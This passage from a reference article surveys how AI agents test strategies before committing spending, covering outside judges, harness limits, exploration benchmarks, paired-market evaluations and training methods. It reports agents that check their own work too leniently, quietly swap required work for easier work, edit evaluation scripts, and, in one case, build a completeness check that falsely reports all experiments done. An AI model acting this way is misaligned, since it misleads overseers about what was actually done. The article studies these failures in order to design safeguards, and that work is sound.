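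These puzzles are unusually easy to experiment on. The agent gets up to 25 turns per puzzle, failed attempts do no damage, and an attempt that works in the simulator is the solution. By contrast, a pilot with 200 dentists gives only a noisy estimate of what the other 4,800 will do.

An accurate score can also favor the wrong candidate. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026), an agent worked on improving a model that predicts how much land wildfires burn worldwide. The agent's two best candidates had overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference too small to matter. But the first lowered the score for northern (boreal) forests by 0.086, and the second by only 0.004. An agent choosing by overall score would have picked the first, despite its much larger drop in accuracy on boreal forests.

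Srinivasan and Paragiri therefore have the results judged outside the agent. A separate program monitors the run and sends a summary of finished results to a second model, which acts as judge. The program can then reject the agent's choice or restart a search that the agent had declared complete. A prompt can't do this because it has no effect once the agent has stopped. In the wildfire run, the judge rejected the top-scoring candidate, and the other one was accepted.

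The clearest evidence comes from that single run, so we don't know how often an outside judge improves the outcome. The judge was also the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, and may miss the same errors. A fixed rule against large losses in any region would have caught this error too, though someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

The dentist agent could face the same problem if all six sales in its pilot came from one chain of clinics, while most of the list is independent practices. With so few sales, though, some group will always look bad by chance, so the agent should name the groups that matter before it sees the results.

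| Design | What decides to run a test | What judges the result | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEM | The model, if past results are not enough | The same model | The agent revises or rejects the idea |
| AI Research Preference Models | The harness, before most new experiments | A model comparing candidates | Another candidate gets the full run |
| PrimeScientist | A formula using scores and remaining budget | The benchmark's scoring method | The branch becomes less likely to be picked |
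| Fork-and-Flush | The harness, at set points in the budget | The task's scoring program | The harness discards the copy |
| HExA | The model | A simulator | The agent tries again and records a lesson |
| Search discipline | The agent, with an outside program that can demand more | A separate model reading detailed results | The program rejects the choice or reopens the search |

### A procedure for builders

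A builder could combine parts of these designs into one procedure. The combination is untested, and the numbers below are only examples for the dentist agent.

1. Set a spending limit. The harness adds up what the agent has spent on a strategy and blocks further spending at $1,000 until there is a test result. It should count the total, since an agent could avoid a limit on single purchases by making many small ones. A very low limit forces pilots for trivial decisions, and a very high one lets the agent spend most of the money first.
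2. Check whether a test is needed. The agent names its core assumption and lists the evidence for it. It may skip the pilot if past sales already settle the question, if it can cheaply undo the action, or if no result would change its plan. A fresh copy of the model should approve this using the records, not the agent's own confidence.
3. Write down the stopping rule. The harness saves it where the agent can't edit it.
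4. Run the pilot. The harness draws the 200 dentists at random and counts paid orders from the payment records. The agent can still write the offer and answer questions.
5. Act on the result. A pass releases money for the next stage, and a failure leaves the limit in place. Several fresh copies then propose what to do next, with access to the files but not the conversation.
6. Save the result with the conditions under which it holds, including the price, the type of customer and the date.

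The pilot becomes a formality if the agent can continue whatever the result. Lee and colleagues examined 64 research runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then built a completeness check from that same schedule. The check showed all 41 experiments as done.

Agents can notice bad evidence without acting on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents on questions about biological data and removed the evidence for the correct answer. The agents noticed that it was missing but often gave the same answer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stopped searching after judging five results useless. A failed pilot should therefore keep the money locked instead of adding a warning that the agent can ignore.

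An agent can also pass a test by lowering the pass mark afterwards. Lee and colleagues found that agents in 21 of the 64 runs had replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes a procedure that makes this harder for an agent that develops spacecraft controllers. To propose an experiment, the agent must fill in a form with a hypothesis and a numerical result that would count against it. The agent can't edit the evaluation code. A separate check repeats the best result with new random seeds and accepts it only if the average beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations of the measured noise.

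A fixed rule can stop a project. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a project in which a program applied a decision rule sealed in advance, returned "No-Go" and halted the work. The paper does not claim that this improved the research, and a badly chosen pass mark could also have stopped a good project. If the dentist agent finds that its order page was broken during the pilot, it should be able to ask for a new pilot with new dentists, but not to reinterpret the old one.

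The third danger is that the pilot tests only the easy part of the plan. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that treated a quick check on five trials as a finished result. In another case, the system reported that a model was learning because its training error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although the model still failed every attempt at the actual task. A dentist agent would make the same mistake if it counted free trials when its plan depends on paid orders.

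Before the pilot starts, a fresh copy of the model could estimate how likely the pilot would be to pass if the core assumption were false. If the pilot offers free trials, that estimate might be 80%, and the harness should then send the design back to the agent, even if the pilot is cheap.

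## Measuring whether an agent tests its strategy

Profit is a poor measure of whether an agent tests its strategy first. In the original dentist campaign, with a prior of 0.4, an agent that runs the $500 pilot and follows the result earns $4,300 more on average than one that runs the campaign at once. But the agent that skips the pilot still finishes ahead in 46% of markets. It does so whenever dentists buy, and also when they don't but the pilot passes anyway, because both agents then run the same bad campaign and one has also spent $500 on the pilot.

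Averaging over more runs reduces chance error slowly. With ten runs each in separate markets, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance error) would be about $4,600, more than the difference. Each agent would need about 47 runs before the difference reached twice its standard error. Each model had three to ten runs in the business simulations.

An agent can also succeed with a false belief. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reviewed 160 replays by the two models. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The first level could be finished despite this mistake, but the second required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing. The model kept clicking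 on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

Agents with very different testing habits can get similar scores. The five models that Karim and Keon tested on their artificial landscape finished within 0.14 points of each other, although repeats made up between 14% and 94% of their measurements. Karim and Keon therefore split each model's shortfall into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate available and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it chose. The three models that repeated most lost 0.94 to 1.04 points through exploration and very little through selection, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness was selection. The final score does not show whether an agent needs more new ideas to reduce exploration loss or more repeats to reduce selection loss. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models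 by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) proposed a similar split earlier. Both methods require the true value of every option, so they work only in simulations.

### Search tasks with traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes three search tasks in which an easy early success leads away from the best solution. In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow one. In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many hidden conditions as it can. Two thirds of the conditions are copies of a single condition, and progress on the others gives no clue about how to satisfy it.

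TreeSearch is the task most like choosing a strategy. The agent uncovers rewards one at a time along the branches of a tree with 772 nodes. Some branches give high rewards at first and then hardly improve, while others start low and rise steadily to the highest rewards. The score is the best reward the agent finds, as a share of the maximum.

With 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.58 on TreeSearch, while a program of a few lines scored 0.94. The program picks its next node at random but favors nodes that follow a high reward, so it always has some chance of trying another branch. GPT-5 came closer on the other tasks, with 0.85 against 0.94 on HillSearch and 0.68 against 0.77 on MaxSatSearch. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that in failed runs, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, entered a branch and followed it to the end, however poor it was.

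These models are now old, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. More reasoning might not have raised its scores, since GPT-5 mini scored lower on all three tasks at the medium setting than at the minimum. Even so, the scores are evidence about the models of 2025, and only weak evidence about those of December 2026.

JafariRaviz and colleagues diagnose early commitment by splitting an agent's query budget across separate runs and keeping the best result. When they split 48 queries into four runs of 12, GPT-5's score on TreeSearch rose from 0.63 to 0.94. A single run could have made the same 48 queries, so splitting can't beat a single run that uses its budget well. If splitting helps a lot, the single run probably got stuck. For example, if an agent escapes the trap 30% of the time with 48 queries and 15% of the time with 12, the chance that at least one of four short runs escapes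 is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%.

The diagnosis can miss problems, because splitting a run into four short ones doesn't help an agent that makes the same mistake in each. GPT-5's single runs scored below the simple programs on both HillSearch and MaxSatSearch, yet splitting raised its score by only 0.03 on HillSearch and lowered it by 0.02 on MaxSatSearch.

### Counting wasted moves

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, wanted a measure that needs only the agent's actions, not its reasoning or a reference solution. Their agents move around a map and see only the cells they have visited and the exits from those cells. Some cells contain tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. The tasks have meaningless names, so the agent can't guess from general knowledge what comes next.

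At every step, a program computes which destinations would be useful. It marks a task as ready if the agent knows the task's location and has met its requirements.

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Cells not yet visited | An exploration error |
| The final task is ready | The final task | An exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready and no cells are left to visit | The ready tasks | An exploitation error |
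| Other tasks are ready and some cells are left to visit | Both | An error of both kinds |

Entering a new cell or completing a task is never an error. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. Under this rule alone, an agent could wander forever between two destinations without making an error, because each step takes it closer to one of them. The program therefore keeps a count that resets whenever the agent makes progress. The count goes up by one each time the agent closes a loop, each time after the second that it crosses the same path, and each time after the second that it visits the same cell. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises the count is an error. An agent that steps back and forth between two cells gets its first error on the third step.

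Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models, and exploitation error for less than 1%. The test setup produces part of this relationship, as they acknowledge, because an agent can't complete tasks it doesn't find.

Some exploration errors were failures of memory. When the harness gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite an up-to-date list of what it had seen and done, its exploration error fell from 0.172 to 0.030 and its success rate rose from 52% to 89%. GPT-4.1 improved by a similar amount. The absolute values are less reliable than the direction of change, because GPT-4.1's exploration error without the list was 0.297 in this comparison but 0.123 in a comparison of prompts, even though its success rate was 63% in both.

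The measure detects aimless movement, not failure to test an assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every map, but in the second half of a run Gemini kept visiting new cells while Claude tended to head straight for a known goal. Neither habit is an error under these rules. An agent running a business could approach a new group of customers every week, never repeat itself, and still not learn whether any of them would pay.

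### Locking on to one of two helpers

Choosing which helper to delegate work to is a small version of choosing between strategies. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers for 50 rounds. One helper answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model did not know these rates, but before each choice it saw how often it had used each helper and how well each had done.

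Across 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one helper within a few rounds and used it almost exclusively from then on. In many runs, they chose the worse helper. Choi and colleagues also ran a standard rule called UCB, which adds a bonus to each helper's success rate, with larger bonuses for helpers the agent has used less. UCB tried both helpers and then mostly chose the better one.

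This is clear evidence of early commitment, but it did little harm. Picking a helper at random and never switching gives an average of 2.5 fewer correct answers over 50 rounds than always using the better one. Trying each helper seven times and then keeping the one with more correct answers still gives about 2.0 fewer, because the better helper often looks worse after so few questions. An agent with only 50 rounds would have little reason to test carefully. An experiment needs a larger gap between the options or many more rounds to show that early commitment does serious harm.

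The same paper's results on prompts differ from those of Park and colleagues. On the maps, telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%. In harder experiments by Choi and colleagues, where several models answered questions together, agents told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that chose partners at random. An unvisited cell on a map is an obvious place to explore, but it's much harder to judge which partner is worth another try, and a general instruction doesn't help with that.

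### Looking for commitment inside the model

A model's internal state might show that it has settled on an approach before its actions do. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B answer each of 100 questions ten times by searching for documents. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers it computes from the text so far. When these states were more similar across a question's ten runs, the runs tended to vary less in length (correlation −0.35, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

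Most of this relationship arises because runs that find the same documents end up in similar states and behave alike. The similarity of the text the runs had read predicted their variation better than their hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for that text, the hidden states no longer clearly predicted the variation. The relationship also disappeared on the harder half of the questions.

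The bigger problem with using this method to find premature commitment is that it detects stability, not error. The model gave a consistent wrong answer to 21 questions and was usually right on 62, and the similarity of its internal states overlapped between the two groups. An agent that settled on dentists correctly would look much like one that settled on them by mistake. A monitor built from three unfinished runs predicted fairly well which questions would produce variable behavior, so it could help a builder decide where to add human review, but it requires several runs of the same task and access to the model's internals.

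Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied when a model commits to a move within a single decision. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small, fully visible map. They cut off its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately, which showed what it preferred at each point. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, and its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

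Someone who reads an agent's reasoning to see when it decides may therefore find out late. The agent could already prefer to skip a pilot before it writes the paragraph weighing whether to run one. But the experiment does not show that the model committed too early, because the model could see the whole map and had nothing left to test.

Okcu and colleagues also used the hidden states to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its choices which positions it valued. The "belief-action gap" is the value the model loses by making a different move from the one its belief favors. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The belief estimates are rough, since they identified the model's exact cell in only 13% of held-out situations after it had reasoned.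 If the finding is right, though, an evaluator has to measure both what an agent learns from a test and what it does afterward.

### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

Newer models far surpass those used in most of these experiments. When *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark in March, people could solve all of its games and the leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the model at 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it reached that score only with the adapted setup.

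The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same two features raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Much of what looked like poor exploration was memory loss, as it was on Park and colleagues' maps. An evaluator should therefore report the harness along with the score, and test an agent in the harness it will use.

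ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra also explored efficiently on the adapted setup, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This shows that some language models can now explore an unfamiliar environment.

Exploring a game is still easier than testing a business strategy. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. An agent can press a button once and know what it does. The dentist agent waits two weeks for a noisy answer and can't restart the market.

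Results from a single model are slight evidence that the difference matters. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, according to ARC Prize. In Karim and Keon's noisy laboratory, it did worse than the guessing rule on the artificial landscape but at least as well on both proteins. It had no notes of its own there, so memory may explain part of this gap too.

### Markets that differ only in the core assumption

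None of the measures so far records whether an agent tests the assumption behind its strategy and then acts on the result. Other process measures come close in some respects. *FML-bench* (2026) uses twelve such measures for research agents, including how widely an agent's programs differ from one another. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) lets an agent explore before it has a task, then measures how much its discoveries help a second, fixed agent. *Arbor* (2026) scores "decisiveness" by how often an agent reverses a decision it had committed to, so it would penalize an agent that rightly cancels a campaign after a failed pilot.

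The design below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. It uses pairs of simulated markets that look identical to the agent at the start, with the same product, budget, sales records and customer list. The strategy's core assumption is true in only one market of each pair. The agent can't tell the two markets apart without gathering evidence, so any systematic difference in its behavior between them must come from something it found out.

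The instructions should include a base rate, for example that about half of similar products have sold well to dentists. Without one, an agent could reasonably skip the pilot if it wrongly believed its chance of success was 95%, and the evaluation would measure its optimism as much as its willingness to test. A second set of pairs without the base rate could measure that optimism separately.

The evaluator also needs a definition of an informative test. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) offers a useful starting point for single actions, counting an action as exploratory if it tests, narrows or rules out a plausible branch and changes what the agent knows. It treats repeated attempts along a branch already ruled out as noise. With paired markets, the evaluator can calculate whether a test is informative instead of judging it. The evaluator runs the agent's test many times in both markets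 and records how often each result occurs. The test is informative if at least one result should change the agent's decision.

The original dentist campaign breaks even when the probability of a good market is 40%. At a base rate of 50%, the pilot that is right 90% of the time is informative because a failure lowers the probability to 10%, which is below break-even. Suppose the agent instead counts how many dentists open the e-mail, and this test passes 55% of the time in the good market and 45% of the time in the bad one. A failure lowers the probability only to 45%, so the campaign still looks worth running and the test does not count. Unlike the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests, this definition doesn't require anyone to work out which guess the agent had in mind.

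The agent then gets two main scores. The first is the share of its budget it spends before it gets the result of its first informative test, excluding what it spends on the test itself. If it never runs an informative test, all of its spending counts. The second is how often it scales up after a pass minus how often it scales up after a failure. An agent that always follows its tests scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores them scores zero.

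The evaluation also needs markets where testing is not worthwhile, or it would reward agents for testing everything. The evaluator can easily build one by adding a line to the instructions saying that the agent can recover $9,000 of its $10,000 if dentists do not buy. Even after a failed pilot, the campaign would then be worth about $600 on average, so the agent should launch it whatever the pilot shows. In other markets, existing sales could already settle the question, or a deadline could make waiting too expensive. The agent can see these facts, and the evaluator checks whether it takes them into account.

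### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose three agents each go through 100 pairs, or 200 markets. Agent A runs the $500 pilot in 160 markets and starts the full campaign immediately in the other 40. Agent B always runs the pilot but usually starts the full campaign whatever the result. Agent C never runs the pilot. Neither A nor B spends anything on the campaign while waiting for a pilot's result.

With a pilot that is right 90% of the time, B can expect 100 passes and 100 failures. Of the passes, 90 come from good markets and 10 from bad ones. A can expect 80 of each.

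| Agent | Markets with an informative test | Average budget spent before the first result | Scaled up after a pass | Scaled up after a failure | Difference | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 of 200 | 20% | 76 of 80 | 12 of 80 | 80 points | $4,400 |
| B | 200 of 200 | 0% | 95 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 10 points | $2,250 |
| C | 0 of 200 | 100% | None | None | Not defined | $2,500 |

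The profit calculations assume that the market affects an agent's choice after the pilot only through the pilot's result. An agent that always ran the pilot and followed its result would earn $5,750.

Agent B has a perfect score for spending because it never commits money before a test. It still earns less than C, because it pays for pilots and then mostly ignores the results. An agent that did nothing would also score well on spending. An evaluator therefore has to publish both scores and the number of markets in which the agent ran a test.

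These scores separate the agents better than profit does. If the runs are independent, A's difference of 80 points has a margin of error of about 9 points, and B's difference of 10 points has a margin of about 8. The $1,900 gap in average profit between A and C is less than twice its standard error of about $1,100, even after 200 markets each. With only ten pairs, A's margin would grow to about 29 points. Ten pairs would be enough to tell A from B, but not to compare two fairly good agents.

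If the evaluation adds 50 markets with the refund and A runs a pilot in five of them, A tests 80% of the time when a test is useful and 10% of the time when it isn't. If B runs a pilot in all 50, that suggests B tests out of habit and can't tell when a test is useful.

The difference in the agent's behavior after passes and failures may not be due to the pilot's result. A good market may also produce other encouraging signs, such as friendly replies, and the agent might be responding to those. To check this, the evaluator could save a run just before the pilot's result arrives, as Business Arena allows, and continue it twice, once with a pass and once with a failure. Everything else the agent has seen would be the same.

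Each pair also covers only the assumption on which its two cases differ. If both markets have the same spam filters, checking the filters does not count as informative, although it may be sensible. A full evaluation would need other pairs that differ in whether the e-mails arrive, or in whether the software can read dentists' records. It should also vary the setting, because AllocBench found that models behave very differently when the same choice appears in a different one.

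### Why the logs have to decide

An agent's own report of whether it tested its strategy is unreliable, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. After the first level of its game, Claude Opus 4.7 could have sincerely said that winning had confirmed its rule, but the rule was false. The AI Village's count of kind acts and Claude Fable 5's completeness check were wrong in the same way, because each agent had measured its success against something easier than the real goal.

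Evaluators can't safely rely on an agent's written reasoning to tell whether it tests its strategy. Okcu and colleagues' results suggest that the reasoning can lag behind the decision. Sometimes evaluators can't see the reasoning at all. In its standard tests of GPT-5.5, ARC Prize received no reasoning from the model and had to use a separate mode to get a description of its thinking.

The harness should record every message, payment and file change with a timestamp, and the simulated market should keep its own record of purchases. The evaluator fixes the scoring rules before the run and hides them from the agent. The agent should have no access to the scoring program, since *Arbor* warns that agents left alone for hours may edit evaluation scripts to raise their scores.

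Timing matters because a pilot and the start of a campaign can look the same in the log, for example as 200 e-mails to dentists. Those e-mails were a test if the agent waits for the orders before it spends more, but not if it sends the other 4,800 the next morning, even if its notes call the first 200 a test.

Agents' reports are still worth collecting, because the evaluator can compare them with the logs. Suppose agent A says that it tested the assumption in 190 markets, but the evaluator finds evidence of tests in the logs for only 160. In the other 30, the agent may have counted opened e-mails as evidence or mistaken its plan for a record of what it had done. A builder who knows which of these happened can correct the mistake, and anyone supervising the agent can judge how far to trust its next report.

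## Training agents to test before they commit

A harness can block spending until a pilot has passed, but the agent may still design a poor pilot or run one it does not need. Training could improve the model's own judgment about when a test is worth running. The obvious method is reinforcement learning on simulated businesses, with final profit as the reward. Profit already reflects each test's cost and savings, so an agent that tests well should earn the most on average. In practice, this training can also teach an agent to skip pilots, or to run them and ignore the results.

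### Why rewarding profit may not be enough

Several of the methods below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Training then makes the actions in an attempt more likely if that attempt's reward was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below.

Suppose every attempt in a group faces the same dentist market. If the dentists will buy, attempts that skip the $500 pilot earn $15,000, while attempts that run it and follow the result earn $13,000 on average, so training favors skipping it. If they won't buy, skipping the pilot loses $10,000 and running it loses $1,500 on average, so training favors running it. Whether the agent ends up with a habit of running pilots depends on how many training markets are of each kind.

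If dentists buy in 90% of the training markets, skipping the pilot earns an average of $12,500 and piloting earns $11,550, so the agent correctly learns to skip. But if it then works where dentists buy in only 40% of markets, the habit costs it $4,300 per market. A developer could build such a training set by accident. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it gets no signal from tasks on which every attempt fails. If the developer drops those tasks, the ones left are those where the model's first idea often works.

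A common version of GRPO also divides each difference by the spread of rewards in the group, which shrinks large differences more than small ones. In a large group where half the attempts run the pilot, training would then favor skipping the pilot once about 75% of markets were good, even though running it is worthwhile until 81% are good.

A test also helps an agent only if the agent uses the result. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B to question a simulated patient and choose a diagnosis, rewarding only the final diagnosis. The reward rose, but the model's questions did not draw out more new facts. The researchers also tested the model with all the patient's answers replaced by "Unknown". This lowered its score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training but only from 61 to 55.5 after,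 so the trained model relied less on what the patient told it.

Their explanation is that each of two weaknesses keeps training from fixing the other. If an agent ignores evidence, good questions get no more reward than bad ones, so training doesn't reinforce them. If it asks bad questions, it gets little evidence to practice on. The same could happen with pilots. At a prior of 0.4, the dentist pilot raises average profit as long as the agent follows about one result in ten and runs the campaign whatever the other results are. At a prior of 0.8, it has to follow more than 83% of them, and training would probably stop the agent from running pilots before it learned to use the results.

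To fix this, Zou and colleagues label individual steps as helpful or unhelpful, for example by whether a question drew out a new fact. Training then moves credit from the unhelpful steps to the helpful ones within the same attempt and leaves the final reward unchanged. This improved results in 27 of 28 comparisons. The diagnosis score rose from 50.5 to 61.25, and the score on one task about guessing a user's preferences rose from 18.3 to 80.3. The second gain looks fragile, and chance seems to matter a lot, because the score fell to 40 when the researchers reversed a tenth of the labels at random but only to 65 when they reversed a fifth.

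Training can also teach an agent to give up on an option too soon. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on bandit problems with five options and 50 rounds, then tested them over 300 rounds. One 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded for copying the choices of UCB, a rule that gives less-used options a bonus. By round 300 it chose the best option 85.7% of the time, up from 63.1% before training. But in five of 64 runs (7.8%), it never chose the best option again after round 50. This never happened with the untrained model. Five runs is a small number, but the model's reasoning supports the finding. It had settled on a version of UCB in which the bonus for a neglected option stops growing, so an option with a few unlucky early results may never be tried again.

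### LaMer: rewarding success over several attempts

One way to encourage exploration is to let the agent try the same task more than once and reward it for later successes too. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the model learns how to learn new tasks without further parameter updates. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called LaMer.

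In LaMer, the agent gets up to three attempts from the same starting point and stops when it succeeds. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and reads it before trying again. If *g*₀, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the rewards from the three attempts, an action at the beginning of the first attempt gets credit for

*g*₀ + γ*g*₁ + γ²*g*₂

where γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. At the default of 0.6, a success on the second attempt is worth 60% of an immediate one. A failed first attempt can therefore earn credit if it helps the second succeed.

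Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with the same model after ordinary training on the same number of attempts. The tasks were Minesweeper, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
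| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and the shopping task, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better overall. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the value of a late success. Based on the Minesweeper figures, LaMer is better than ordinary training if a success keeps at least 36% of its value with each further attempt. Ordinary training would be better for an agent whose first failure uses up most of its budget.

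The comparison also favors LaMer somewhat, because the evaluation had the same format as its training. Its results on kinds of household tasks it had not trained on are better evidence that the model learned something general. LaMer succeeded at 81% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36% for ordinary training. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because its attempts have to run one after another. Keeping only the reflections, without the full record of earlier attempts, raised the Minesweeper result to 80.5%.

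Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested how well such training carries over to different games. They trained models on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, and tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Each game allowed three episodes of at most ten steps. Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.2 on the test games, and larger models gained more than smaller ones.

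These methods weigh early attempts differently. Lin and colleagues count every success equally, LaMer discounts later ones, and *MAGE* (2026) rewards only the final episode. A reward like *MAGE*'s doesn't penalize early failures, which suits practice games. An agent that pays for its tests with real money would learn to overspend on them unless the final reward also subtracted those costs. A dentist agent also can't restart its market, so it can only make its first attempt small.

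### Calibrate-Then-Act: giving the agent an estimate first

In ordinary training, a model has to learn both how likely its assumptions are to be true and how to act on those probabilities from a single reward. Calibrate-Then-Act, a method by Ding and colleagues, separates the two. Another program estimates the probabilities from past data, the agent receives them in its prompt, and GRPO trains the agent on a reward that shrinks with every test.

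In their file-reading task, where the agent can test a file's format before it runs its code, a correct answer earns

*d*<sub>u</sub><sup>*U*</sup> × *d*<sub>c</sub><sup>*C*</sup>

where *U* is the number of tests, *C* is the number of times the agent runs its code, and the two discounts set how much each costs. A wrong answer earns nothing. Suppose each test keeps 90% of the reward. If running code keeps about 95%, an agent that guesses wrong once and then gets it right earns 0.90, while one that tests twice and runs its code once earns 0.77. If running code keeps only 66%, the same two approaches earn 0.43 and 0.53. A good agent should therefore change its approach with the costs.

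Plain reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average reward from 0.229 to 0.259 but did not teach it when to test. The model always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, whatever the penalties. File names in the training data gave clues to the format, but the model did not learn to use them to skip tests. When it was given estimates from a small separate network trained on the same data, it sometimes ran its code before testing, and did so more often when the penalty for running code was small. Its average reward was then 0.268.

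Reward rose by only 3.5%, so the change in behavior is more interesting. It also shows that outcome rewards can produce too much testing as well as too little. They produced too much here because testing first is a safe habit for an agent that cannot tell which files are predictable.

The model already had some of the necessary reasoning ability. On a Pandora's box puzzle with three boxes, the untrained Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the probabilities and in 23% when it did not. Missing information explains much of that gap, since nobody can choose well between the boxes without knowing the probabilities. But even with the probabilities, the model followed the best policy in only 20% of games when it had to answer without reasoning first.

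### Teaching an agent when to stop and when to plan

An agent that tests also has to recognize when it knows enough. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to do this with pairs of nearly identical examples that call for opposite decisions. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate conversations between doctors and patients on 1,233 diagnosis problems, and measured after each answer how often another model could name the right diagnosis. They selected conversations in which one answer raised that success rate by at least 50%, and labeled them "terminate". Then they replaced the last question and answer with a less useful one, so that the success rate fell below 30%, and labeled the new version "continue". GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the labeled conversations and explanations.

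Without such pairs, fine-tuning made the model more likely to stop as a conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. With them, it tended to stop just after the answer that mattered. On 200 skin-disease problems from outside its training, it also beat a rule of stopping after a fixed number of questions, though by less than on familiar problems.

The benefit of the written explanations is less certain. Models trained on the pairs alone correctly identified whether a test conversation contained enough information 84.9% of the time. Adding explanations lowered this to 66.3%. Liu and colleagues argue that explanations helped the model form more general internal representations, but their evidence is a test on about 30 conversations with wide margins of error. In their main comparison, explanations did improve the timing of the stop.

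A developer could make similar pairs for pilots. In one record, the agent sent 200 e-mails and received eight paid orders by the end of the 14-day wait. The other record is the same except that the eight orders are for free trials. Only the first is evidence for scaling up. An agent trained on many such pairs would be less likely to learn to scale up after any pilot followed by a confident summary.

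In CaRT, a separate model asks the questions, so the trained model learns only when to stop. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to decide when to plan and to do everything else. Planning resembles testing because the agent spends effort now on something that may improve its later actions. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, agents that planned at intervals did better than agents that planned at every step or never planned. Telling a model to plan only when necessary did not work, because it usually planned at every step or not at all.

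Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. A larger model first played 1,024 games, writing a plan every 2 to 12 steps, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the smaller model for progress in the game and penalized it for the length of each plan. After reinforcement learning, a model that could plan did better than one that never planned if it had first gone through the imitation stage, and worse if it had not.

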